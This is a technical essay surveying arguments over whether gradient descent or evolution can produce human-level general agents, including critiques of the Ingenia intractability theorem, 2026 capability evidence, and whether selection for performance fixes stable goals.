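If human-like behaviour belongs to an evolvable class, one could build a network whose starting weights encode the mutation scheme and use SGD to feed it the data. The network would in effect simulate evolution, so it would need as much compute as evolution plus an overhead, and the figures in the table would apply again. The proof does not show that an ordinary network with random starting weights would learn the same behaviour, or that it would do so with less compute.

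The theorem also concerns whole classes of functions, and conditions that organisms don't influence. Human evolution fits neither description.

Gradient descent has a practical advantage because each step takes little computation. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to need far less computation than evolution on many problems, but this is an engineering observation that has to be tested on real networks.

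### Do people search for learning algorithms or write them?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes objects to the analogy itself, which he takes to combine three ideas: people run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, while people have no idea how the result works; and the inner algorithm by itself is the general intelligence. He expects at most two of these to be true.

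Byrnes argues partly from history. Engineers who wanted a machine that flapped its wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested things, rather than breeding body plans over many generations. People likewise invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this makes sense because automated search is the best way to get programs that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks on a supercomputer, so trying out millions of them would take a huge amount of computation. They also rest on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves.

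He prefers to compare the genome with the code that programmers write, and a training run with learning in a single lifetime. Engineers then do the work that evolution did, which considerably changes the estimate of the computation needed. Under the very simple neuron model, a brain of 10¹¹ neurons performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years, and training runs passed that figure around 2020.

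The obvious counterexample is in-context learning. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, found the methods a language model uses to learn from examples in its context window. Byrnes conceded in an update that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "sorta" learns this way, but doubted that such learning would be enough for general intelligence. A person who reconciles two conflicting ideas can build on the result for the rest of their life because the brain keeps changing, while GPT-3's weights stay fixed once training ends.

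The comparison with flight is also weaker than it looks, because machine learning depends on automated search on a huge scale and aircraft designers never did. Machine learning has got this far by searching and may well go further that way. Researchers have also used search to find learning rules. In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues reported that an evolutionary search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. That is modest support, since people wrote the rest of the system and chose a set of candidate rules that included this one.

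So far, people have designed the transformer and the training procedure, and gradient descent has found nearly everything else, including some ways of learning. Byrnes was right that nobody would start from nothing, as evolution did, but his objection doesn't count against the feasibility of general agents. If people can write the learning algorithm themselves, they have even less need to match evolution's resources.

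### Whether text can stand in for evolution

Animals are born with some of what evolution learned, while a training process may begin with random weights. Valiant has remarked that training may need to cover what evolution learned as well as what an individual learns. The environments in which our ancestors evolved no longer exist, and nobody recorded the data from them.

In 2025, two researchers disagreed about whether human text can fill this gap. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models are a dead end. He said that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that a squirrel does this without anyone showing it the right action. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, which gives it neither a goal in the world nor a way to detect its errors. He thought that understanding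 a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that animals are a misleading model because they are born with so many of their abilities. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, without learning by trial and error, because evolution set up most of its brain in advance. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they need a substitute. Karpathy called pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a network to the point where reinforcement learning can work. He said pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds general machinery such as in-context learning. He thought only the second effect was really like evolution, and that the stored knowledge might even get in the way.

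A comparison of sizes supports that distinction. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. It can hold a design for a learner and some instincts, but not an encyclopaedia's worth of facts. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and much of what the model stores is closer to encyclopaedic knowledge.

The learning theory supports Karpathy's view that training needs a starting point. When reinforcement learning rewards only final answers, it can make a useful method more common only after the model has produced it. Human text is full of worked steps, from proofs to repair manuals, and a model that has learned to imitate them produces useful attempts often enough for rewards to reinforce them. Sutton's complaint is stronger where people never wrote the steps down or never knew them, because the model must then discover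 something from its own experience, and imitation can help only indirectly.

The use of text also changes what the argument from evolution can show. If a model trained on human writing becomes a general agent, this is evidence that training can produce general agents in a world that already contains them. Engineers don't need to know whether gradient descent could also have produced one on a planet without them, which is a separate question.

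### Evidence from current systems

General-purpose models trained by gradient descent now do a wide enough range of work to be better evidence than the analogy with evolution. They were trained by the method in question, and we know how much computation it took. The observation selection effect doesn't apply to them, because we would have been here to see training fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also fills in tax forms, designs circuit boards and operates ordinary software through the screen. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. This result is directly relevant to competence in unfamiliar environments, the hardest part of the definition of a general agent to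 meet, although the games are much simpler than most environments people have to cope with.

Models can also complete long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this by a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

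The same multiple on this scale can represent different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Everyday work gives lower figures than benchmarks do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

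| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at a success rate of 80%, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. He takes this as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. That is fair, but it does little to support the view that training can't produce general agents at all, since the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

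Tasks that nobody can check automatically give a better reason for doubt. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

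This is roughly what we would expect if the premise about the environment is now the one in most doubt. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Natural selection had a score for every kind of judgement, because each could affect how many descendants an organism left, but the score arrived only about once a generation.

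Yet people were never selected for choosing good research directions. Their judgement about this must come from abilities that evolved for other purposes and from what they learned through culture and experience. Skills acquired under one kind of score can therefore carry over to work that was never scored. How far skills from training on checkable tasks will carry over is an empirical question. Results from 2026 show a good deal of transfer between checkable tasks but much less to open-ended ones.

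## The argument that learning provably cannot produce human-level AI

Sceptics have very different reasons for thinking that trained systems will fall short of human abilities. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments about language models into five kinds, according to what they claim about human-level language:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
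| A computer could produce it, but perhaps not in a feasible time | Fodor's argument that thinking involves a search too large to carry out |
| A fast enough program exists, but a language model can't learn it from feasible amounts of data | The proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
| Language models can't represent such a program | The comparison with "stochastic parrots", which stitch together word sequences they have seen |
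| Producing language isn't computation at all | Bender and Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

The proof in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* is the most precise of these arguments. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation and allow that it may take only polynomial time. But they claim that nobody can feasibly find a program that does it.

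### The learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation s, described by n bits, with something a person did in it. She can draw as many records from a distribution D as she has time for. The records contain no errors, and she may use any method, including ones not yet invented. Besides time, her only constraint is that the finished program must fit into K bits of memory.

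Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the ones that people might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random is right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr Ingenia needs a program A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

and her method only has to find one with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, provided that they don't shrink faster than one over some polynomial in n. If there were two possible behaviours and one right answer, a method that reached 51% accuracy one time in a hundred would be good enough.

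Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia theorem" is that the problem is intractable. They make Dr Ingenia's task much easier than a real engineer's, so they regard the result as a lower bound on the real task's difficulty.

### The proof

The proof borrows its difficulty from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the records are strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and someone guarantees that one of two things is true:

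1. Some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts more than a fraction 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)) of the labels, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The problem is to determine which case holds.

A feasible method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One could run the method on the labelled strings, with K set to k, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the method succeeds one time in a hundred, 500 runs will almost certainly include a success. Testing each of the 500 programs on 250,000 fresh examples is enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%. If the best program clearly beats guessing, the first case holds. Otherwise, the second does.

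But *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast randomised methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the Ingenia theorem also depends on that assumption.

### Why the memory limit matters

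In the cases that Hirahara proved hard, the perfect program computes a parity function. Gaussian elimination finds hidden parities quickly. As Hirahara explains, finding some rule that fits the data is easy, but deciding whether a sufficiently short program can express the rule is hard.

Suppose there are 10,000 variables and the hidden subset consists of the prime-numbered positions. Gaussian elimination produces a list of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, which takes 10,000 bits to store. A program that tests for primes could be under 1,000 bits long. The list fits if K is 11,000, so the learner can stop there. If K is 1,000, the list doesn't fit, and the learner has to recognize that the positions are prime.

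An engineer with memory to spare therefore avoids the difficulty on which this proof relies. But if secure ciphers exist, no feasible method learns every fast program, even when the only limit on memory is what a feasible method can write down. The stricter memory limit matters mainly because it lets the proof use only a standard assumption about NP. Hirahara reports that there is a fundamental obstacle to proving the same result from NP-hardness without that limit, and the known proofs without it use stronger assumptions about cryptography.

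### The distribution changes in mid-proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they introduce Dr Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a fast program could generate.

The proof depends on the second meaning. It applies a method that supposedly learns human behaviour to bit strings labelled by a parity function. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on those strings, in which case the argument would fail at its first step. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix does require the method to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement, the proof is sound, but it shows that no feasible method can learn from examples every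 quickly computable function, which computer scientists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper.

He illustrates the mistake with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. SAT is as hard as any problem in NP, but some formulas are easy, such as those in which each clause has only two terms. A proof that a particular formula is hard has to use some property of that formula, and the Ingenia proof doesn't use any property of human beings.

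One can see this by replacing human behaviour in the theorem with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no system can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. Guerzhoy concedes a remote possibility that ImageNet is an intractable problem that somebody solved anyway, so he gives a second example that is certainly easy, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

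The brightness rule is just as easy to learn for images of any size. The example therefore also answers the possible defense that photographs are a narrow domain, whereas people cope with an unlimited variety of situations. The proof doesn't use the variety of human situations, so appealing to that variety can't defend it.

### Attempts at a repair

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the theorem is beyond repair. He describes three obstacles that a corrected version would have to overcome.

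Nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour, but we do know that it is highly structured. Records of human chess moves, for example, have to reflect the rules of chess. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and its first author both imply that it matters that the proof only considers distributions a fast program can sample. But that condition excludes very little. It allows a "person" whose response to every situation is a cryptographic scrambling of that situation's description. The paper doesn't prove that human behaviour is nearly as unconstrained as this.

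A second way to repair the argument is to find a part of human behaviour that no system can learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including those that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts this, since people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. If the data leave it out, the problem may no longer be interesting. No system can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random pad, but that isn't evidence about intelligence. If people only carry out algorithms already published as code, a system can learn those algorithms from the code.

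The third obstacle is inductive bias. For any particular computable function there is a learner that suits it, even if blind search would take forever. This point is stronger than Guerzhoy's wording suggests, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour and let Dr Ingenia use any method, including ignoring the data and printing that program. Printing it takes a fixed amount of time, however long the descriptions of situations become. AI-by-Learning is therefore trivially tractable for the actual distribution of human behaviour, as long as the program fits in memory.

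This doesn't help an engineer, because nobody knows the program. But it means that being more careful about D cannot turn the Ingenia theorem into a theorem about human behaviour while "any method" remains in it. The theorem would have to cover a class of possible behaviours or restrict what the engineer starts with.

### Conclusions about real systems

Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to existing AI. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that its errors can't be kept small. They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the capacities separately wouldn't help either, because engineers who could feasibly combine them would have solved the intractable problem. They say that if an AI system seems very human-like,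 "you are not testing it critically enough".

They also write that current systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard, which is only to do noticeably better than random behaviour. A reply 100 characters long is a string of 800 bits. Even if a trillion trillion such strings were sensible replies to some question, the chance that a random string would be one of them is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. A language model that answered one question in a hundred sensibly would pass easily, and today's models do far better than that. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to predict what a system will do at the sizes that engineers work with.

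Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. That year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in stronger terms in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. Their preprint doesn't cite Guerzhoy or discuss the change in the meaning of D. In a footnote to it, they add that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and deny only that they can do so across all domains.

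The theorem does not support the comparison with the sun, because it contains no constants and so implies no number of years. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps runs in exponential time, but at n = 10,000 it takes only 1,024 steps.

The theorem is also about imitating people. Dr Ingenia's program has to choose behaviours that people might show, so a chess program that found moves no human would consider would count as a failure. Systems trained by reinforcement learning are rewarded for succeeding at a task, whether or not they do it as a person would. Even a correct proof that human behaviour is too hard to copy would leave open whether a machine could be as capable as people using different methods.

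### The dilemma from evolution

Van Rooij and colleagues don't explain how natural selection produced human minds. They mention evolvability only as one of the claims that computational models can help assess. But the question is awkward for them, because the methods Dr Ingenia is allowed to use include simulating evolution.

Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks the first is clearly easier to accept, because doubting P ≠ NP is merely unusual, while believing in such extreme luck is extravagant. So a sceptic who takes P ≠ NP for granted may be begging the question.

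The dilemma usefully challenges sceptics, but it leaves out some options. One is that the problem is intractable in general but was still feasible at the size evolution faced. Cotra estimates that animal evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations, or roughly 2¹³⁶. A search that needed twice as many operations for each extra unit of size could have reached size 136 within that total, without luck and without contradicting P ≠ NP. One success therefore can't refute an exponential lower bound, which describes how the number of operations grows with size.

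Language may also be an easy member of a class that contains hard ones, just as some instances of SAT are easy to solve. This seems the most natural explanation, since it requires neither luck nor a major breakthrough in computer science. It also removes the reason to think that training must fail.

The dilemma has another gap when applied to learning from data. Evolution had to produce some creature with a rich language, but that language didn't have to match one that already existed. Matching an existing language can be far harder. A computer can instantly set up a new cipher by choosing a random key, while learning to encode messages exactly as an existing cipher does may be infeasible. Someone could therefore consistently hold that evolution's task was feasible and that Dr Ingenia's isn't.

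Children are a better counterexample. A child learns to match an existing language within a few years, from examples and conversation. The child starts with an evolved brain, so this shows only that the task is feasible from a suitable starting point. But that is enough to refute the claim that the behaviour itself is too complicated to learn. A sceptic can still argue that engineers can't find a good enough starting point, which the Ingenia theorem doesn't address.

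### No free lunch

A shorter argument against general intelligence uses the "no free lunch" theorem. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the passage. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.)

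The theorem is correct and easy to prove. If a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for a million of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, then exactly half of the labellings that agree with what it has seen give any particular new input a 1, and the other half a 0. Averaged over those labellings, any learner's predictions on new inputs are right half the time.

But that leaves 48,576 inputs unlabelled, so the average covers 2^48,576 labellings, and fewer than 2^1,001 of them have a program of 1,000 bits or less. Almost all the others have no discoverable pattern on the inputs the learner hasn't seen. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* make the same objection. A general agent has to do well on the problems agents actually face, and these aren't a random selection from all labellings.

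MIRI uses the Moon as an example. Natural selection did not prepare humans for it, but astronauts can function there because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to still be useful. Humans would also do badly in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past.

To use the theorem as an argument against human-level AI, one would have to show that a general agent's tasks are close to random labellings. But people would then be no better at those tasks than machines. Human intelligence isn't general in this sense either, which is no reason to think that machines can't match it. The theorem does establish that a successful learner must have a suitable inductive bias, but not whether training can supply one.

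### Hidden parities

Another argument starts from proofs that gradient descent can't learn long parity functions from answers alone. One might infer that if training fails on such a simple rule, it will surely fail on something as complicated as human thought.

How easily a function can be stated is a poor guide to how easily it can be learned. A parity function is easy to state but hard to detect, because knowing only part of the subset of bits it depends on doesn't help predict its output. Many partial clues help with recognising a dog, even though the rule for doing so is hard to state. The argument therefore needs evidence that general agents must learn functions like parity. People are a bad example of such agents, because someone shown 60 rows of 50 bits, each with the right answer beside it, won't see which 25 columns matter, however long they look.

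People who solve the problem use Gaussian elimination, on paper or on a computer. A language model that has learned to program can do the same with rows in its context window, so gradient descent doesn't have to store the hidden subset in its weights. When the subset contains every bit, people are usually told to count the ones and check whether the total is odd, rather than working out the rule from examples. A language model can also learn that instruction from its training text.

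If some of the answers contain random errors, people and machines are equally unable to solve the problem. Nobody has identified the kind of task that an argument from parity would need to succeed, which is one that people can do, that conceals a long parity or something equally featureless, and for which training can't supply the intermediate steps, instructions or tools that people use.

### What a valid proof would need

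A proof that training can't produce a general agent would first have to define success by specifying tasks and how well the system must do them. People would have to meet this standard, or the proof would not be about human-level ability. The standard would also have to measure competence rather than resemblance to humans.

The theorem would then have to state what engineers may use. If they may use anything, they could always build in the answer from the start. If they may use only random starting weights and final answers, the theorem could well be true, but it would not apply to systems that learn from worked solutions, computer code and their own successful attempts. A useful restriction would fall between these extremes and would have to cover both the designs engineers have now and those they could plausibly find.

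The proof would have to show that the tasks in the definition are hard to learn. Showing that a class containing them is hard to learn isn't enough, unless a further argument extends the result to typical members of the class, as the symmetry of random weights does for parities. To support conclusions about the next few decades, the proof would also have to give the numbers of examples and computing steps required at realistic sizes.

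Finally, a sound argument could not also rule out human intelligence. Evolution, childhood and culture used finite resources to turn simple organisms into general agents. The argument would have to rest on something in that history that training lacks and can't feasibly obtain, such as a lucky feature of early nervous systems or hundreds of millions of years of interaction with a real environment. Such claims could be true, but they are mostly about biology and engineering, and complexity theory could supply at most one step of the argument.

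Exact proofs of this kind exist for narrow targets such as fixed parity functions, which take one line to define. No one can yet define human-level ability that precisely, which is also an obstacle to proving that training will succeed. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. In his 2026 paper, he expects that if a machine with human-level language ever appears, it will appear before anyone proves that one is possible.

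## Whether selection for performance fixes a stable goal

The arguments for and against human-level AI are about what a system can do. A very capable system could still use its abilities to pursue many different goals, and it might not keep the same goals for long. A goal is stable if it keeps directing a system's behaviour when the system's circumstances or abilities change, or when the system is trained further.

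### Target, behaviour and goal

If sugary berries are good for a bird, its ideal function in Valiant's model is "eat if the berry is sugary". This function is the target of selection and describes which responses leave more descendants, but nothing in the bird has to represent it. Selection produces a rule for behaviour, such as "eat if the berry is red".

A goal is part of how a system chooses its actions. Suppose a bird predicts the outcomes of different actions, prefers those that give it more sugar, and acts accordingly. If someone hangs a net over a berry bush, this bird looks for another way in, while a bird with only a reflex to peck at red berries does not.

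Valiant's theorems are about behaviour. His formula for performance depends only on the ideal function, the organism's responses and the distribution of conditions, so organisms that give the same responses get the same score, whatever happens inside them. Extending the model to agents that plan wouldn't change this, because a policy is also a function from inputs to actions.

### What performance leaves open

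Performance equals 1 minus twice the fraction of wrong responses. If ε is 0.02, evolvability requires a performance above 0.98, which allows wrong responses in just under 1% of the conditions an organism meets. Suppose an organism always does the opposite of the ideal response in one situation that makes up 0.5% of its experience, and responds ideally in all others. Its performance is 0.99, which is above the threshold.

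A smaller ε would exclude this organism but not one that fails in a rarer situation. To rule out complete failure in a situation with frequency p, ε must be at most 2p. If the situation arises once in a million experiences, ε must be at most 0.000002, and the resources that evolution needs grow with 1/ε.

No value of ε rules out errors in conditions that never occur. Suppose berries have ten yes-or-no attributes, and in the bird's forest the red berries are exactly the sugary ones. In 512 of the 1,024 possible conditions, a berry is red or sugary but not both, and the bird never meets any of these. "Eat if red" and "eat if sugary" both have a performance of 1, yet they give opposite responses in all 512. In total, 2⁵¹² functions have a performance of 1 in this forest.

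Distribution-independent evolvability would guarantee that selection could adapt the birds to a new forest where the sugary berries are blue, but not that the birds would respond correctly when they arrived.

Selection doesn't even keep the birds on their current rule. In Valiant's proof for conjunctions, a single mutation can swap one variable for another. Swapping "red" for "sugary" is neutral in this forest, so when no variant is beneficial, the next generation may inherit either rule. The population could switch back and forth for thousands of generations without performing any worse, and chance would determine which rule it had when the first blue berry appeared.

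### Drifting targets

The theorem of Kanade and colleagues on drifting ideal functions is a result about stability, but what stays stable in it is performance. They replace the single ideal function with a sequence f₁, f₂, and so on, one for each generation. The sequence drifts at a rate of at most Δ if, for every i,

Pr[fᵢ₋₁(x) ≠ fᵢ(x)] ≤ Δ,

where x comes from D. The distribution itself never changes. If the best response changes only in conditions that never occur, the formula counts no drift at all.

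Their proof extends Feldman's equivalence between evolution and correlational statistical query (CSQ) learning to slowly drifting targets. In their construction, an organism uses a working hypothesis h for a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its responses. It uses the remaining ε/2 to test queries and store the answers for a new run of the learning algorithm. When the run ends, its output replaces h and another run begins. The target drifts slowly enough that each h performs well until its replacement is ready.

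They found a more natural process for linear separators over n inputs with a threshold of zero, provided that the inputs are equally likely to point in every direction. Each mutation then rotates the boundary between yes and no by a small angle, and the population can tolerate a drift of

Δ = ε/(8π³n)

per generation. Until performance is close to perfect, at least one rotation gains eight times as much performance as this drift can take away.

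The drift rate that the proofs allow depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. If each input instead varies independently and is normally distributed with its own unknown spread, the proven rate is ε⁶/(2304n). For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is almost a million times slower. For conjunctions under uniform inputs, it is ε²/144, whatever the number of variables. The proofs guarantee success at these rates, but real populations might cope with faster drift.

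Performance stays high because the organisms' responses keep changing. Suppose the ideal function turns steadily in one direction at the fastest rate the theorem permits, in the symmetric case with ten inputs and ε = 0.1. If a population with perfect responses then stops evolving, its performance falls to 0.9 after about 1,200 generations and to 0 after about 12,400. A population that keeps evolving scores at least 0.9 in nearly every generation, but once the ideal function has reversed, its responses are almost exactly the opposite of its ancestors'.

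Whether a goal survives such a change depends on why the ideal function moved. If sugary berries gradually turn from red to blue, a bird that seeks sugar and can learn will keep its goal and change its responses. If sugar gradually becomes poisonous, selection will replace the sugar-seekers with birds that avoid it. The population tracks the target in both cases, but the goal persists only in the first. Tracking also requires selection to continue, whereas an agent with a stable goal must keep it even when selection has stopped or favours something else.

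### Why selection might produce goals

Valiant's model doesn't explain why an organism would have goals at all. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, offers one explanation. A long evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, but only the individual knows where food is at the moment. If evolution builds in a desire for food and the individual uses local knowledge to satisfy it, the resulting choice can be the best possible one.

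A neuroscience review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, similarly argues that it is better for genes to specify rewards and punishers than to specify actions. This greatly simplifies the genotype and leaves the animal free to choose its actions during its life.

Economists represent an individual's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how strongly the individual prefers it. Robson (2001) defines rationality as the extent to which an individual maximises utility while using all the available information. Since selection favours organisms with more surviving descendants, one might expect evolved utility functions to depend only on the number of surviving descendants.

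*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) summarises one of Robson's reasons why utility functions include more than offspring. Individuals have to learn from experience which foods are best where they live, and births provide too small a sample to learn from. If offspring survived 60% of the time on one diet and 50% on another, a parent would need about 130 births on each diet for the better one to come out ahead 95% of the time. An individual that values certain nutrients directly can learn much faster, because it gets feedback from every meal.

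Samuelson and Swinkels' own explanation is that organisms misjudge the consequences of their actions. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as food. Accepting leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent sees only a signal about each probability, and it must convert both signals into estimates by the same rule, however reliable each one is. Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the act of accepting has an additional utility y. The agent therefore accepts if

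y + estimate of p > estimate of q.

Selection adjusts y to make success as likely as possible. The best y is zero if p and q are equal on average in the cases where the agent estimates them to be equal. Otherwise, selection favours a utility for the act itself. That utility measures how far the agent misjudges the act in close cases, not how valuable the act is. For example, an agent that fully understood how eating affects survival and reproduction would need no taste for food.

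In one of their examples, p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best y is then 1/3. The table gives the resulting chances of success and adds the case of an agent that also knows q.

| What the agent knows | No utility for accepting | Utility of 1/3 for accepting |
|---|---|---|
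| p only | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| p and q | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste for accepting helps an agent that doesn't know the true value of q. If the agent learns that value, it accepts every time, and its success rate falls from 52.5% to 50%. Because its goal stayed the same when its abilities improved, its behaviour now fits the target less well.

The model assumes that the agent maximises utility and that selection finds the best values. It therefore helps explain which goals selection would favour in an agent that already has goals, but not how such an agent arises.

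### Goals that change with the situation

The best utility function may also depend on what the agent can see. In a second version of the model, Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak the agent would have to hunt for with one that is ready to eat. Eating has the same utility in both situations, but selection can attach a further utility to leaving a visible steak uneaten. They prove that this further utility is useful unless a single utility of eating corrects the agent's misjudgements in both situations.

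For example, suppose that accepting succeeds with an average probability of 9/16 for both a hunt and a visible steak, and rejecting succeeds half the time. The benefit of hunting varies more, so the agent's information about it is more useful, and selection should override the agent's judgement less. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the visible steak. Selection can produce both by giving the agent a utility of 1/8 for eating and a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak.

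An agent like this may be tempted by food it would never have gone looking for. The agent may also pay to avoid restaurants where it knows it would resist the steak, because resisting is unpleasant. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that such conflict can improve decisions in the environment where it evolved, so it need not be an evolutionary error or a result of living in a new environment.

Selection should make some motives resistant to new information. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite, and people who cross safely see no sign of snakes. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. A poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill is more dangerous on any one occasion, but the survivors learn to avoid it. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes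 that persists even when a person is told that a particular swamp is safe.

Selection may also favour motives that shift with experience. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, analyse choices over time in a setting where adjusting an agent's current utilities to its past experience is advantageous. An agent that foresees these adjustments may make worse choices because of them. Separating the utility that drives choices from the utility the agent later experiences reduces the problem. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this separation may explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

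### Several goals in one system

A system that evolved for a single purpose may not have a single goal. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, mathematically analysed decision-making structures under natural physiological limits. They found that the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if selection acts only on the whole system. The result does not show that internal conflict is always optimal.

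Simulations of artificial agents support the same conclusion. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning had to keep several physiological variables in balance. Agents made up of subagents, each responsible for one variable, did this much better overall. Because the researchers built in the subagents, the experiment is evidence that the arrangement is useful, but not that training would produce it.

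Whether a system like this has a stable goal may have no simple answer. Each part could keep the same aim for life while the system's behaviour changed, because different parts prevail in different circumstances.

### What the theorems imply about stability

While selection continues in the same environment, the theorems offer some protection against goals that regularly lead to bad responses, because such goals lower performance. A population that has evolved to a performance of 0.98, for example, can't be making mistakes in 5% of the conditions it meets. But selection doesn't favor one goal over another if both lead to the same responses.

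When the environment changes, the theorems guarantee nothing about behaviour in the new conditions until selection has had time to act there. The result on drifting targets shows that performance can recover or keep up when selection starts to favour something else, but it doesn't show whether organisms keep their goals and learn new ways to achieve them or acquire new goals.

None of this is evidence that evolved or trained goals will be unstable. Many learners generalise well because their inductive bias is suitable, and goals may do so for the same reason. In the berry example, whether birds come to seek sugar or redness depends on what their genomes can easily encode and which mutations are common, and Valiant's definition lets both vary freely.

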